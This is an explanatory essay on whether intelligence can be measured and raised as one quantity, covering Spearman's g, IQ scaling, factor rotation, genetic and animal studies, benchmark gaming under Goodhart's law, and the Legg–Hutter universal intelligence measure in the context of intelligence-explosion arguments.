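# Can intelligence be measured and raised as a single quantity?

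## What a single number for intelligence is and what raising it would mean

Intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. People commonly speak of it as an amount, as if one person has more than another, a chimpanzee has less than either, and an AI system falls somewhere on the same scale. For over a century, psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and combined the results into one score. The idea of intelligence as an amount matters more in discussions of AI, because some forecasts assume that engineers, or the machines themselves, can increase it.

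The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known forecast of runaway machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumed the process would repeat, with each system building a better one. Leading AI companies now talk openly about having AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

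In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the reasoning in steps. He begins with the first machine more intelligent than any human and calls the margin between it and its maker δ. If a machine that exceeds its maker by at least δ can always build a successor that exceeds it by δ again, the chain eventually reaches a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is that the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, in which case intelligence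 never rises more than about 21 percent above where it began.

Both calculations assume that "10 percent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument needs intelligence to be a real property by which different systems can be ranked, and he also offers a version that avoids this assumption. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads Good as presuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines, grants the concept for the sake of argument, and attacks the predicted growth instead. Other critics object to the concept itself. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, complains that people picture intelligence as a sound level in decibels, which one need only turn up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a graph of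 intelligence growing exponentially puts intelligence on the vertical axis, which requires a way of ranking minds from less to more intelligent.

### Correlation and the general factor

The case for a single quantity started with correlations between human test scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and a negative correlation means high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, people who score one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread in a group) above average on the first test score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the second.

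The British psychologist Charles Spearman collected such figures among schoolchildren. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took boys at a preparatory school, noted their places in four school subjects, adjusted for age, and added a ranking of their musical talent and a laboratory test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. The correlations were these:

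| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

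Every entry is positive. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another. The pattern is only a tendency, as Spearman made clear when he noted that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually".

Spearman also saw that the figures in the table shrink at a fairly steady rate as one reads to the right or down. Dividing each entry in the classics row by the one below it in the mathematics row gives 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English, 1.47 for pitch and 1.24 for music. Apart from pitch, the ratios are nearly equal. A single shared ingredient would produce this regularity. If each test correlates to some degree with the ingredient, and the tests have nothing else in common, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their separate correlations with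 it. Any two rows of the table then differ only by a constant multiple.

From this Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in varying measure, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses leave open whether the shared ingredient is one thing. Some of the evidence was thin. The main pitch result, for example, rests on 22 boys. At a village school, Spearman corrected the correlation between intelligence and the sensory tests for errors of measurement and got a figure slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He averaged it with other estimates, got almost exactly 1, and declared that what the ratings of intelligence had in common was the same thing that the sensory tests had in common. The positive manifold has held up far better than this claim.

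Spearman's reasoning grew into factor analysis, a family of methods for explaining correlations among many scores with a few unobserved dimensions. The general factor, or g, is the dimension that captures what a whole set of mental tests has in common. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Researchers still argue over whether g is a real property of brains or a by-product of many interacting abilities.

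### Four tests worked through

An invented example shows what such percentages mean. A large group of people takes four tests, in vocabulary, mental arithmetic, memory for digits, and rotating shapes in the mind. Each test correlates 0.5 with each of the other three. Rescaling each test to an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 gives the tests equal weight. The four tests together then contain 4 units of variance.

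The first principal component replaces the four scores with one while losing as little information as possible. It is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most among the people tested. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased without limit by choosing bigger weights. Since the four tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, at one half each.

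The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 from the tests themselves, plus twice the correlation for each of the six pairs of tests, which gives 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10. Weighting every score by one half divides the variance by four, giving 2.5. Each row of the correlation table also adds up to 2.5, because it contains one 1 (the test with itself) and three entries of 0.5. This row sum is the table's largest eigenvalue, the variance along its longest direction, and it is 62.5 percent of the total variance of 4. Three further directions account for 12.5 percent each.

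If the tests had been uncorrelated, any one direction would have carried 25 percent of the variance. So the single score is a good summary here, and it is the best choice for someone who can know only one fact about each person. But people with different strengths can get the same total. A person who scores one standard deviation above average on all four tests gets the same total as a person who scores two above on vocabulary and arithmetic and average on memory and shapes. An employer hiring a proofreader or an air traffic controller would want the ability profile, which lists each test score separately.

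Factor analysis gives a slightly lower figure for the same table. If one common factor explains everything the tests share, each test must correlate about 0.71 with it, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The factor accounts for half the variance of each test. The component's 62.5 percent is larger because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

Both percentages were calculated from the correlations of 0.5, so they are not evidence about what causes those correlations. A single mental resource used in all four tests would produce this table, and so would four separate abilities that help one another grow during childhood. Both accounts predict the same sixteen numbers, so further analysis of those numbers can't show which is right.

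### IQ and its missing units

IQ, short for intelligence quotient, is the familiar name for a one-number summary of a person's mental test results. In 1912, William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman built this ratio into the Stanford-Binet test of 1916, according to the historical sketch in *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*. Later test makers dropped the ratio. A modern IQ is a test score scaled so that the population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

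Test makers convert raw scores to IQs by rank. They give the questions to a large sample of people of the same age, work out what share of the sample each raw score beats, and look up where that share falls on the bell-shaped normal curve. A raw score that beats half the sample becomes 100. One that beats 84 percent lies one standard deviation above the middle and becomes 115, one that beats 97.7 percent becomes 130, and one that beats 99.9 percent becomes about 145.

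The IQ calculation uses only the order of the raw scores. If the test makers squared every raw score first, the gaps between people's raw scores would change drastically, but everyone's IQ would stay the same. The test makers therefore impose the bell shape, and the even spacing comes with it. The procedure doesn't establish that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. And if everyone in the population improved by the same amount, the average score on a newly calibrated test would still be 100.

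Many scales rank things without equal steps between the ranks. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the example of the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. The step from 9 to 10 need not be the same amount of hardness as the step from 2 to 3. According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, IQ scores are "at best" on this kind of scale, so the same difference in points need not mean the same difference in ability at every level. Percentage comparisons require both equal units and a true zero. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ with inches, litres and grams, for which zero means none at all. IQ has no such zero, so a person with an IQ of 110 is not 10 percent more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

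For most uses of test scores in schools and clinics, it is enough that the scores rank people. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* reports that Binet, whose scale for French schoolchildren was the ancestor of the Stanford-Binet, knew that it was not a true measure of intelligence but thought it equivalent to one for practical purposes. Good's argument requires more than a ranking, at least once someone attaches a growth rate to it. Thorstad notes that growth can be relative, so that going from 1 unit to 2 matches going from 2 to 4, or absolute, so that it matches going from 2 to 3. Neither comparison is meaningful on a scale that gives only rank.

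Ord thinks the problem of units is much less widely recognised than the problem of ranking, and illustrates it with chess. Players' Elo ratings come from their results against one another, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its Elo rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, and it is hard to see why either should count as the real one. If a measure climbs without limit before some fixed date, so does its logarithm, so Ord can ask whether an explosion of that extreme kind is possible without settling on a unit. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another. Some recent models of self-improving AI avoid the difficulty by tracking how efficiently a system uses computing power, which does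 have units. Ord comments that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

### Three claims about one number

People who speak of raising intelligence usually have three claims in mind at once:

- One number summarises ability.
- One cause lies behind the number.
- Acting on that cause, or on the number, raises ability in general.

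One can claim that a single number summarizes intelligence well, that it reflects a common cause, or that this cause can be changed. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next. A table of correlations can establish that one number is a good summary. Economists summarize thousands of prices in a single index, which is useful even though no one thing sets all prices. To show a common cause, researchers have to look outside the table, at brains, genes or how children develop. Even a proven cause might be impossible to change, for instance if it were fixed before birth.

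The claim about raising ability can also be true when the claim about a common cause is false. If every child in a class is equally short-sighted, eyesight explains none of the differences in the children's marks. Glasses would still raise every child's marks in every subject where the teacher writes on the board.

The general factor is a dimension along which individuals in a group differ. Treating it as a quantity inside one individual is a further claim. One person who takes four tests once has four scores but no correlations, so researchers must test the same person many times to find out how abilities vary together within that person. In the COGITO study, as *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes it, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 completed twelve tasks of perceptual speed, memory for events and working memory on about a hundred separate days, over an average of 197 days. Schmiedek, Lövdén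 and colleagues (2020) used daily records of this sort in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They found that abilities do not vary together within a person from day to day in the way they do across people. *Binet's Error* similarly argues that the growth of a child's intelligence and the differences between children of the same age have different mechanisms. Neither paper refutes a common cause of the differences between people, but both count against directly interpreting that cause as a level that rises and falls inside each person.

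Good's argument is about how machines change over time, so it relies on the claim that some intervention raises ability in general, including the ability to build the next machine. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reasoned similarly that a system with uneven abilities could get stuck wherever it lacks competence, while a system equally capable across domains could improve itself in every respect that its design requires.

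### Language models, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the network so that it predicts the next fragment of text more accurately. The network's average error on text it has not seen is called its pretraining loss. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check, so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks. To compare models, developers and outside testers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the share each model gets right. Some also combine scores from many benchmarks into one capabilities index.

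Benchmarks differ from school examinations in that developers know them, compete on them, and can choose training material to suit them. This makes benchmarks vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people aim at the measure itself. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down after governments began using them to set policy.

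Among people who have not been trained on the four tests, someone two standard deviations above average in vocabulary will, on average, be one standard deviation above average in arithmetic, memory and shapes. If an average person drills word lists until their vocabulary score rises by two standard deviations and nothing else changes, their score on the first principal component rises by 2 × ½ = 1 unit. The component's standard deviation is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58, so the person moves up by 0.63 of a standard deviation, or about nine and a half points on a scale like that of IQ. This higher score would normally predict better arithmetic, but the person's arithmetic has not improved. If the drilling had also raised the other three test scores, the higher overall score would have been justified. The only way to find out whether the training carried over is to test the person on something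 it did not cover.

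## The view that the general factor is a real cause

Many psychologists believe that g, besides summarizing test scores, reflects something about the brain that varies from person to person and affects performance on every mental test. Spearman held this view and, in *The Abilities of Man* (1927), compared g to a supply of mental energy that drives many engines, each suited to one kind of task. A person with plenty of energy does well at most things, and a person with an unusually good engine for music does especially well at music. The energy was a guess, and later psychologists mostly dropped it but kept the idea of a common cause.

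Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, made the most detailed case for this view in *The g Factor* (1998). Vocabulary questions and abstract puzzles have almost no content in common, yet both are good measures of g. Jensen concluded that g can't be a skill or a body of knowledge and must be explained by biology, perhaps by how quickly and reliably nerve cells process information. The sociologist Linda Gottfredson was more interested in how g is useful. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) quotes her widely accepted definition of intelligence, which covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience and ends with a "broader and deeper capability for comprehending our surroundings". Gottfredson sees g as the ability to handle complexity, so she expects it to matter more in a surgeon's job than in a packer's.

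### Carroll's hierarchy and Thurstone's axes

Spearman's original theory held that performance on each test depends on only two factors, g and one specific to that test. The theory failed when psychologists analysed larger batteries (sets of tests) and found that some tests, such as vocabulary and spelling, correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would imply. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), uses this to argue against the whole idea of g. He points out that a table of positive correlations may need any number of dimensions to explain it, and that tables of mental tests have always needed more than one.

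John Carroll's theory includes narrower abilities as well as the general factor, g. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling and memory span. The middle layer contains a handful of broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge), memory and speed. These broad abilities correlate with one another, and g, at the top, accounts for what they have in common. *Pathfinder*, which introduces a short test of g, reports an average correlation between tests of about 0.30 in a meta-analysis of similar size. Jensen noted in *The g Factor* that g accounts for less of the variation in test scores among people in the upper half of the IQ range.

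The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had raised a more basic objection in the 1930s. Factors are axes that an analyst draws through the data, and the correlations don't determine the direction of those axes. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.6 with each other, two spatial tests do the same, and every verbal test correlates 0.3 with every spatial test. An analyst can reproduce these correlations with a general factor on which all four tests load 0.67, plus a second factor on which the verbal tests load 0.39 and the spatial tests −0.39. The correlation between two verbal tests is then 0.67² + 0.39², or about 0.6, and the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test is 0.67² − 0.39², or about 0.3.

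If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, the verbal tests load 0.75 on one new axis and 0.20 on the other, and the spatial tests do the reverse. A verbal factor and a spatial factor have replaced the general factor. Both descriptions give exactly the same correlations, so the table provides no reason to prefer one over the other.

Defenders of g reply that the small loadings of 0.20 arise because the analyst forces the axes to stay at right angles. If the axes can tilt until each test loads only on its own factor, the two factors correlate 0.5, and factoring that correlation produces g again one level up. Thurstone himself came to accept correlated factors, and Carroll's hierarchy uses them. The dispute resurfaced in 2012, when a Canadian university announced that a paper in the journal *Neuron* "debunks the IQ myth". Haier (2014) objected that the paper's method forced the factors to be independent,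 so it could hardly show that there was no g. The objection is sound, but it only restores the correlation between verbal and spatial ability, and a single shared cause is just one possible explanation of that correlation.

### Whether different tests find the same g

If g depended on which tests were in the battery, it would be an arbitrary mixture, as the psychologist John Horn argued. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested whether it does with 436 adults aged 18 to 79, mostly twins who had grown up apart and the twins' relatives and spouses. Over about a week, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries. One battery emphasises verbal knowledge and finding rules, and another emphasises visual patterns and nonverbal puzzles. The third is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test that mostly asks people to answer in their own words. No task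 appeared in more than one battery.

The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately and estimated the correlations between the three factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The correlations could easily have been lower, as in the example with verbal and spatial tests, where the common factor of an all-verbal battery would correlate only 0.5 with that of an all-spatial one. Johnson and colleagues also found that models without Carroll's middle layer fitted clearly worse, and they warned against treating the abilities outside g as noise. They estimated that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability.

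A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), compared the general factors from five test batteries given to 500 Dutch seamen. They correlated at least 0.95 with one another, except for the factor from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has four very similar puzzle tasks. The lowest correlation with that test was 0.77, so a narrow battery gives a somewhat different g. For children's tests, Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?*, found three correlations above 0.95 and others of 0.89 and 0.92.

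The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that finding a general factor is trivial because one always appears when every correlation in a table is positive. A theorem of matrix algebra guarantees that the first principal component will then give every test a positive weight. The discussion thread *g a statistical myth* quotes a passage in which Shalizi accepts that g describes many of the correlations but calls it a myth that g reveals anything beyond the positive correlations.

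In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard responds to Shalizi's suggestion that tests correlate because test makers throw out the ones that don't. Dalliard answers that some of the best psychometricians spent their careers looking for mental tests that don't correlate positively with the others, and found none. This is a good reply about where the positive correlations come from, but it doesn't address Shalizi's main point, that they can arise without any single common factor.

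The agreement between batteries doesn't settle that point either. If 28 tests all correlate 0.3 with one another, for whatever reason, and are split into two batteries of 14, people's plain totals on the two batteries will correlate 0.86, and the figure approaches 1 as the batteries get longer. The batteries' general factors, which leave out whatever is specific to each test, will correlate exactly 1. Thousands of small overlapping processes could produce the correlations of 0.3 just as well as a single cause could. Johnson and colleagues knew of the general problem and dismissed an earlier set of correlations, between 0.93 and 0.999, because of a 1938 theorem that almost any two positively weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests will correlate highly. Their own study used different tests in each battery, so it answers Horn's objection much better than Shalizi's.

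Even when the general factors from different tests agree, a person can get a different IQ on each test. If total scores on two tests correlate at 0.86, the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of about eight IQ points. Grieder, Bünger and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of overall scores from different batteries found limited agreement for individuals.

### Reification

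In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He pointed out that correlations are easy to find. His age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all gone up over the same years, so a factor analysis of them would yield a strong first component, but nobody would look for an entity behind it.

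Measurement theorists distinguish a reflective factor, which causes the scores, from a formative factor, which only summarises them (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, *More than "just 1 g"?*, 2026). The temperature of a room acts like a reflective factor when it causes ten thermometers to agree. A price index is formative because it summarises prices and does not make bread dearer. *g as Bridge Model* (2022) takes a position in between. It treats g as a deliberately crude model of both the everyday idea of intelligence and brain mechanisms, and argues that such a model can be worth having even though it matches neither closely.

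Jensen answered Gould that every science works with causes that nobody can observe directly. Scientists keep such a cause if it explains more than the observations that first suggested it. By this standard, the evidence for g has to come from outside the test scores.

### School and job performance

Scores on mental tests predict school results very well. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found that general ability at age 11 correlated 0.81 with overall examination performance at 16. Kaufman (2012) compared the general factor in cognitive tests with the one in reading, mathematics and writing tests, using American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The two factors correlated about 0.83, so they are closely related but not identical. Part of the agreement arises because IQ tests and school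 tests both include vocabulary and arithmetic.

The correlation is lower for jobs, and a recent revision lowered it further. In 1998 the personnel psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reduced it to 0.31. Most of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Researchers can rate the work only of people who were hired, and if employers hired the high scorers, the narrower range of scores makes the correlation look too small. Earlier researchers had therefore adjusted the figures upward. But most of the studies tested existing employees who had not been selected on the test, so the range of their scores had hardly narrowed and the adjustment was far too large. A correlation of 0.51 accounts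 for about a quarter of the variation in rated performance, while 0.31 accounts for about a tenth. Structured job interviews predict performance better, with a correlation of 0.42.

Even the lower figure is useful to an employer with many applicants, but it is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems. *Pathfinder* reports that g accounts for most of what cognitive tests can predict about education, work and life, and Burkart and colleagues say that it predicts better than specific abilities do on their own. But most jobs call on several abilities, so a total score would usually predict performance better than any single ability, even if the abilities had separate causes.

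### Genes shared across abilities

Genetic evidence is harder to dismiss. The genetic correlation between two tests is high when the same DNA variants tend to raise or lower both scores together. *Genetics and intelligence differences* reports that genetic correlations between cognitive tests are typically above 0.6, about double the ordinary correlations between scores. It calls the explanation, that many of the same genes affect different cognitive abilities, the "generalist genes" hypothesis.

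de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for a general factor directly in DNA data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had seven short tests, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people taking each. The scores correlated 0.23 on average and the genetic influences on them 0.53. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance, but the figure for individual tests ran from 9 to 95 percent. At the top was a task of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. At the bottom was reaction time, how fast people press a button when two cards match. This is awkward for anyone who hopes, as Jensen did, to find the source of g in simple mental speed.

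The study also tested individual stretches of DNA. If a variant acts through a common cause, its effects on the seven tests should be proportional to the tests' loadings on the genetic factor. The researchers found 30 regions associated with genetic g, and only 3 of these departed clearly from proportionality. Another 21 regions departed from proportionality but were not linked to g. One of the exceptions is a variant in APOE, a gene known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Its effects mostly followed the loadings, but it had no detectable effect on verbal and numerical reasoning. Older participants do about as well as younger ones on that test, so the gene probably affects how the mind ages.

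The 27 regions that passed are the closest thing so far to direct evidence of a common cause, although the effects are tiny and a small departure from proportionality would be hard to detect. De la Fuente and colleagues say they can't determine from their results why abilities correlate. For example, a variant might affect one ability that then helps others to grow, which would also spread its effects across the tests. Their participants were all of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom.

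Recent genetic studies have mostly found differences among abilities that a single general factor does not capture. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) compared the same genetic factor with 20 outside traits. Fifteen had significant genetic links with g, but for five of the 20, including years of education and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the pattern across tests was too uneven for g to explain the whole connection. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) split the genetics of test performance into reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge, using about 439,000 people for the last of these. The three abilities' genetic correlations with schizophrenia, autism and several other conditions differed in size and even in direction, which a single score would have obscured. According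 to PsyPost's *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable*, a large meta-analysis also found that specific abilities are as heritable as general intelligence.

None of this refutes a common cause, since Carroll's hierarchy allows for genes with narrower effects. But nobody has yet identified the cause. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, a 2022 study that looked for the brain processes behind the shared genetics, acknowledges at the start that the biological mechanisms common to different abilities have remained "relatively elusive".

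### General factors in animals

If g comes from some basic property of brains, other species might have it too. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it most consistent in mice, where a first factor usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in learning tasks such as mazes, odour discrimination and avoiding shocks. This factor also predicts performance on reasoning problems outside the original battery, and measures of fear or physical fitness don't account for it.

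Studies of other primates are smaller, and their results are less consistent. A study of 22 cotton-top tamarins found a general factor, and so did one of 99 chimpanzees, where differences in the factor were about 53 percent heritable. Another team tested 106 chimpanzees and found two factors instead. Thurstone's problem also applies to the study of 99 chimpanzees, where the general factor is visible before the axes are rotated and seems to vanish afterwards.

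Across 62 primate species, one factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation in how often scientists had reported innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. This factor describes differences between species and could exist even if individuals within each species showed no general factor.

Percentages of variance can make these results look stronger than they are. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185, compared with about 0.3 for people. In a battery of five tasks, the usual number for mice, correlations of 0.185 produce a first component with 35 percent of the variance, while completely unrelated tasks would give 20 percent.

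Several biologists also objected to Burkart's interpretation. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled their objection *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Burkart and colleagues themselves ask for more validation, particularly in primates. Researchers have since become more careful about the label. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but declines to call it g until it can be linked to something besides the test scores.

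### What the view predicts about raising intelligence

If g is a common cause of test scores, an intervention that raises it by one standard deviation and changes nothing else should raise each score by that test's loading on g, in standard deviations. Johnson and colleagues published loadings for their 42 tests, and the table converts five of them into gains on an IQ-like scale with a standard deviation of 15.

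| Test | Loading on g | Predicted gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigrees (working out family relationships) | 0.85 | 13 |
| Wechsler vocabulary | 0.81 | 12 |
| Raven's matrices (completing abstract patterns) | 0.67 | 10 |
| Digit span (repeating strings of numbers) | 0.52 | 8 |
| Lines and Dots (tracing a path through a grid) | 0.31 | 5 |

Improving one of Carroll's broad abilities should have narrower effects. Better memory would raise scores on digit span and similar tests but leave vocabulary scores roughly unchanged. Drilling a single test should raise scores on that test alone. Jensen therefore proposed checking interventions by correlating the gains on each test with the tests' loadings on the general factor. He was pessimistic about the outcome, and in a much-disputed 1969 article he argued that programmes to raise the IQs of disadvantaged children had largely failed.

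The prediction also assumes that the loadings, which come from differences between people, describe how abilities change within one person, and they may not. A programme could also easily pass Jensen's check without affecting a common cause. In Johnson's data, the tests that load most heavily on g include vocabulary, spelling and general information, which children learn at school, so a programme that simply taught more of this material would produce its biggest gains on tests with high loadings. Gains on tests that nobody teaches would be better evidence. If the programme had raised a common cause, it should add about 10 points on Raven's matrices and 5 on Lines and Dots for every 12 it adds on vocabulary.

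## The view that one scale can be defined for every kind of mind

The general factor describes how the members of a group differ on the same tests, so it cannot be used to compare a person with a chess program. Some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence without human test scores, as success across many environments. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that observes and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts definitions of this kind among the closest to a consensus.

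### The Legg–Hutter formula

In the formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payment rule are the environment. The agent's score is:

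Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. Σ means adding up the terms for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward, the total it would collect on average in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

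The formula needs unequal weights because equal weights over infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

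IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue does poorly at everything else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might score higher than a human.

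AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It starts with the weights in the formula, updates them with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI. The score can't be calculated exactly either, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents in randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

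Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the measure to describe a continuum of intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), although they don't apply the score literally. The continuum runs from systems at about the median human level, through superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to have uneven abilities, even though the score would rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms were ideal. The known brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, so maximising the score directly is impractical.

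### A toy case with two reference machines

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn the following rewards in them.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.253. Agent B scores 0.266 by the same sum, so B ranks higher. B's lead of 0.8 in the third environment adds only 0.025 to the total, as much as a lead of 0.1 in the first. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

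The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of reference machine, an idealised computer on which the programs run. If a different reference machine gives the three environments complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits, their weights become 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.03125. A then scores higher, 0.466 to 0.334, though both agents behave as before.

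A well-known theorem shows that the complexities measured on two machines differ by at most the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a very long string, but the Legg–Hutter formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a 100-bit translator would allow a weight to change by a factor of 2^100. In the toy case, the ranking reversed even though no complexity changed by more than one bit.

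*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted average of this type is equivalent to performance in one particular environment. For the toy case, that environment could be a lottery that places the agent in the first, second or third environment with probabilities 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. With the other reference machine, the probabilities would be 16/19, 2/19 and 1/19. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a single task, even if it is a very varied one.

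### Bad universal priors and the replies

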